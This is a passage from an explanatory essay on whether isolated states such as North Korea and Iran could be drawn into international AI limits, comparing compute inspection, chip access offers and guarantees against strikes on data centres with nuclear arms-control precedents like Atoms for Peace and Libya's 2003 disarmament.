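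Countries that want rules can adopt them without the objectors. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, recommend the method that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Its supporters set a deadline and allowed majority voting, so no single government could block the text, and 111 states signed. They concede that the United States, Russia and China did not sign. North Korea and Iran did not sign either, and a UN official told the Council in April 2026 that North Korea had been testing ballistic missiles with cluster warheads. Such a ban works mainly through reputation, which has little influence on a state that few others deal with.

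Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control. North Korea and Iran are not G20 members, so they would have no say in the compact's terms, but it could affect them through their suppliers China and Russia, which are members. Iran does belong to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation alongside China and Russia, and Beijing could propose AI rules to it directly there.

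### Reactors, chips and chatbots

In return for giving up nuclear weapons, NPT members get help from the IAEA in areas ranging from cancer treatment to power stations. Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy told CyberScoop that this help is the main reason most states are enthusiastic about the agency.

Several AI proposals contain a similar bargain. Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and control chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undermining the arrangement. Paul Scharre of CNAS suggested in CyberScoop that countries that accept the controls could get easier access to powerful models for peaceful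 work.

O'Keefe's title refers to Atoms for Peace, the programme of nuclear assistance that President Eisenhower announced in 1953. The programme's history is a warning about generous offers. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor in 1967 and weapons-grade fuel to run it. When Iran first enriched uranium to 20 per cent in 2010, its official reason was the need to refuel that reactor.

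Power reactors have turned out to be much safer to provide. Iran's reactor at Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, according to the Associated Press. That is too low for a bomb. Russia has agreed to take back the used fuel, which contains plutonium, and could stop supplying fuel if Iran misused the plant. The operators must shut the reactor down to change the fuel, and inspectors can count the fuel rods.

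An AI data centre has no equivalent of low-enriched fuel. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same cluster can serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would be a modest gift for a country of Iran's size, but it could reach the MIRI draft's banned level of 10^24 operations in about 12 days. Inspectors would have to monitor what the chips were doing as well as count them, and the results of a forbidden job would fit on a hard drive.

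Access to a model on a foreign company's computers is easier to control than hardware, since the company can close an account. But the company may not be able to tell whether a request for help with network software comes from a hospital or a hacker, and Iranian and North Korean officials would be reluctant to let an American company read their questions. Renting computing power in a member country's data centre, which the MIRI draft allows, is a middle option between supplying hardware and supplying model access. The isolated state never holds the hardware, and inspectors can examine each job.

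Any such offer also has to compete with free models. A government can download a Chinese open-weight model that is a few months old, without accepting inspectors or conditions. Outsiders would have to offer newer models or much more computing power, which are the things they most want to withhold. A halt in AI development would make this harder, because there would be no newer public models to offer as an incentive.

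Narrow systems are the most promising exception. A model that forecasts floods, reads X-rays or detects crop disease is useful to a poor country and would be hard to turn into a weapon. But these benefits seem too small to change a government's mind about superintelligence. A ruler like Kim might also see a general chatbot that talks freely to his citizens as a threat. The offers that matter to both governments would probably have little to do with AI, since both have repeatedly asked for sanctions relief and an end to the threat of attack.

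### The Libyan precedent

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after secret talks with Britain and the United States. American aircraft flew out the nuclear equipment, and Washington lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In March 2011, during an uprising, the Security Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians. NATO's air campaign helped the rebels win, and in October they killed Gaddafi. Days after the bombing started, North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a trick to make the country easier to attack, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, drew a similar lesson.

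Defenders of the intervention reasonably argue that Libya was years from a bomb, with most of its centrifuges still in boxes. They add that the revolt began at home, that nobody had promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people, and that he gained seven years of trade and recognition he would not otherwise have had. These points would do little to reassure a ruler who fears that disarming will get him killed. In April 2018 John Bolton cited Libya as a model for North Korea, and in May Pyongyang threatened to cancel the Singapore summit.

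The Libyan precedent should weigh less in AI talks with North Korea than it did in nuclear talks. An AI agreement would not ask Kim to give up his warheads, and he has no large AI project whose loss would expose him to invasion. Libya is a closer comparison for Iran, which has no known nuclear weapon to fall back on.

The MIRI draft forbids members to use a strike on an AI project to overthrow a government, but Libya also raises doubt about whether that limit would hold. The 2011 resolution had a limited purpose too, yet within weeks the leaders of the United States, Britain and France said that Gaddafi had to go. Russia and China, which had abstained, later complained that NATO had gone far beyond the mandate. That experience makes them less likely to approve a loosely worded right to attack data centres.

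Promises may also not last long enough. The halt proposed in the MIRI draft might continue for decades, but the Agreed Framework with North Korea lasted eight years, Gaddafi's understanding with the West a little over seven, and Iran's sanctions relief less than two and a half before the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018.

### Protecting inspected data centres from attack

Iran's conditions in 2026 are a good guide to what an isolated government would want in return for inspection. Iran told the IAEA that the standoff would continue "until the root causes of the present situation are addressed", according to the Associated Press. The table compares Iran's main demands with what an AI agreement might have to provide.

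| What Iran asked for in 2026 | Equivalent in an AI agreement | Who would have to deliver it |
|---|---|---|
| An end to American threats against its nuclear sites | A promise not to attack inspected data centres | The United States and Israel |
| IAEA condemnation of the earlier attacks | A ruling against a member that strikes without cause | The United States and China, since each can block a Council decision |
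| Confidential treatment of what inspectors learn | Secrecy about chip locations and workloads | Inspectors, and the governments that employ them |
| Oil sales and an end to the naval blockade | Sanctions relief in exchange for AI limits | Mainly Washington |
| Keeping its diluted uranium, and a shorter pause in enrichment | Keeping some computing capacity at home | Washington and Beijing |

A promise not to attack inspected sites has a working precedent. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of them every January, a practice they continued even after their armed conflict of May 2025. But each can retaliate in kind, and an isolated state without data centres could not. Without that threat, a rule can fail. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under IAEA safeguards. The Security Council, including the United States,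 unanimously condemned the attack but imposed no penalty.

A guarantee against attacks on data centres would need a penalty that the attacker could not veto, such as losing its own right to inspect others. It would have to include Israel, which has attacked nuclear sites in three countries and would not be a founding member under the MIRI draft. It should cover only declared sites and lapse if the host government expelled the inspectors. It would also have to hold during wars fought over other issues, since the strike on Sharif University's computing centre in April 2026 was part of a general war. Military commanders would probably resist that condition, especially if the enemy's army was using the same computers.

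Daley warns that inspection creates a risk because reports on chip use can reveal how fast a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites support its security services. He proposes letting the inspected state check what inspectors have collected and passed on. This would reduce the risk, but he doubts that any safeguard could stop intelligence agencies from learning things in other ways.

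Putting the computers in another country could avoid much of this problem. North Korean and Iranian universities could use a data centre in China, which neither the United States nor Israel would be likely to bomb, and American inspectors could check the jobs run there. Iran might object to depending on China, and the United States would have to tolerate advanced chips being used by both governments. But China might be willing to cut off the service after a violation, since doing so would not endanger either regime.
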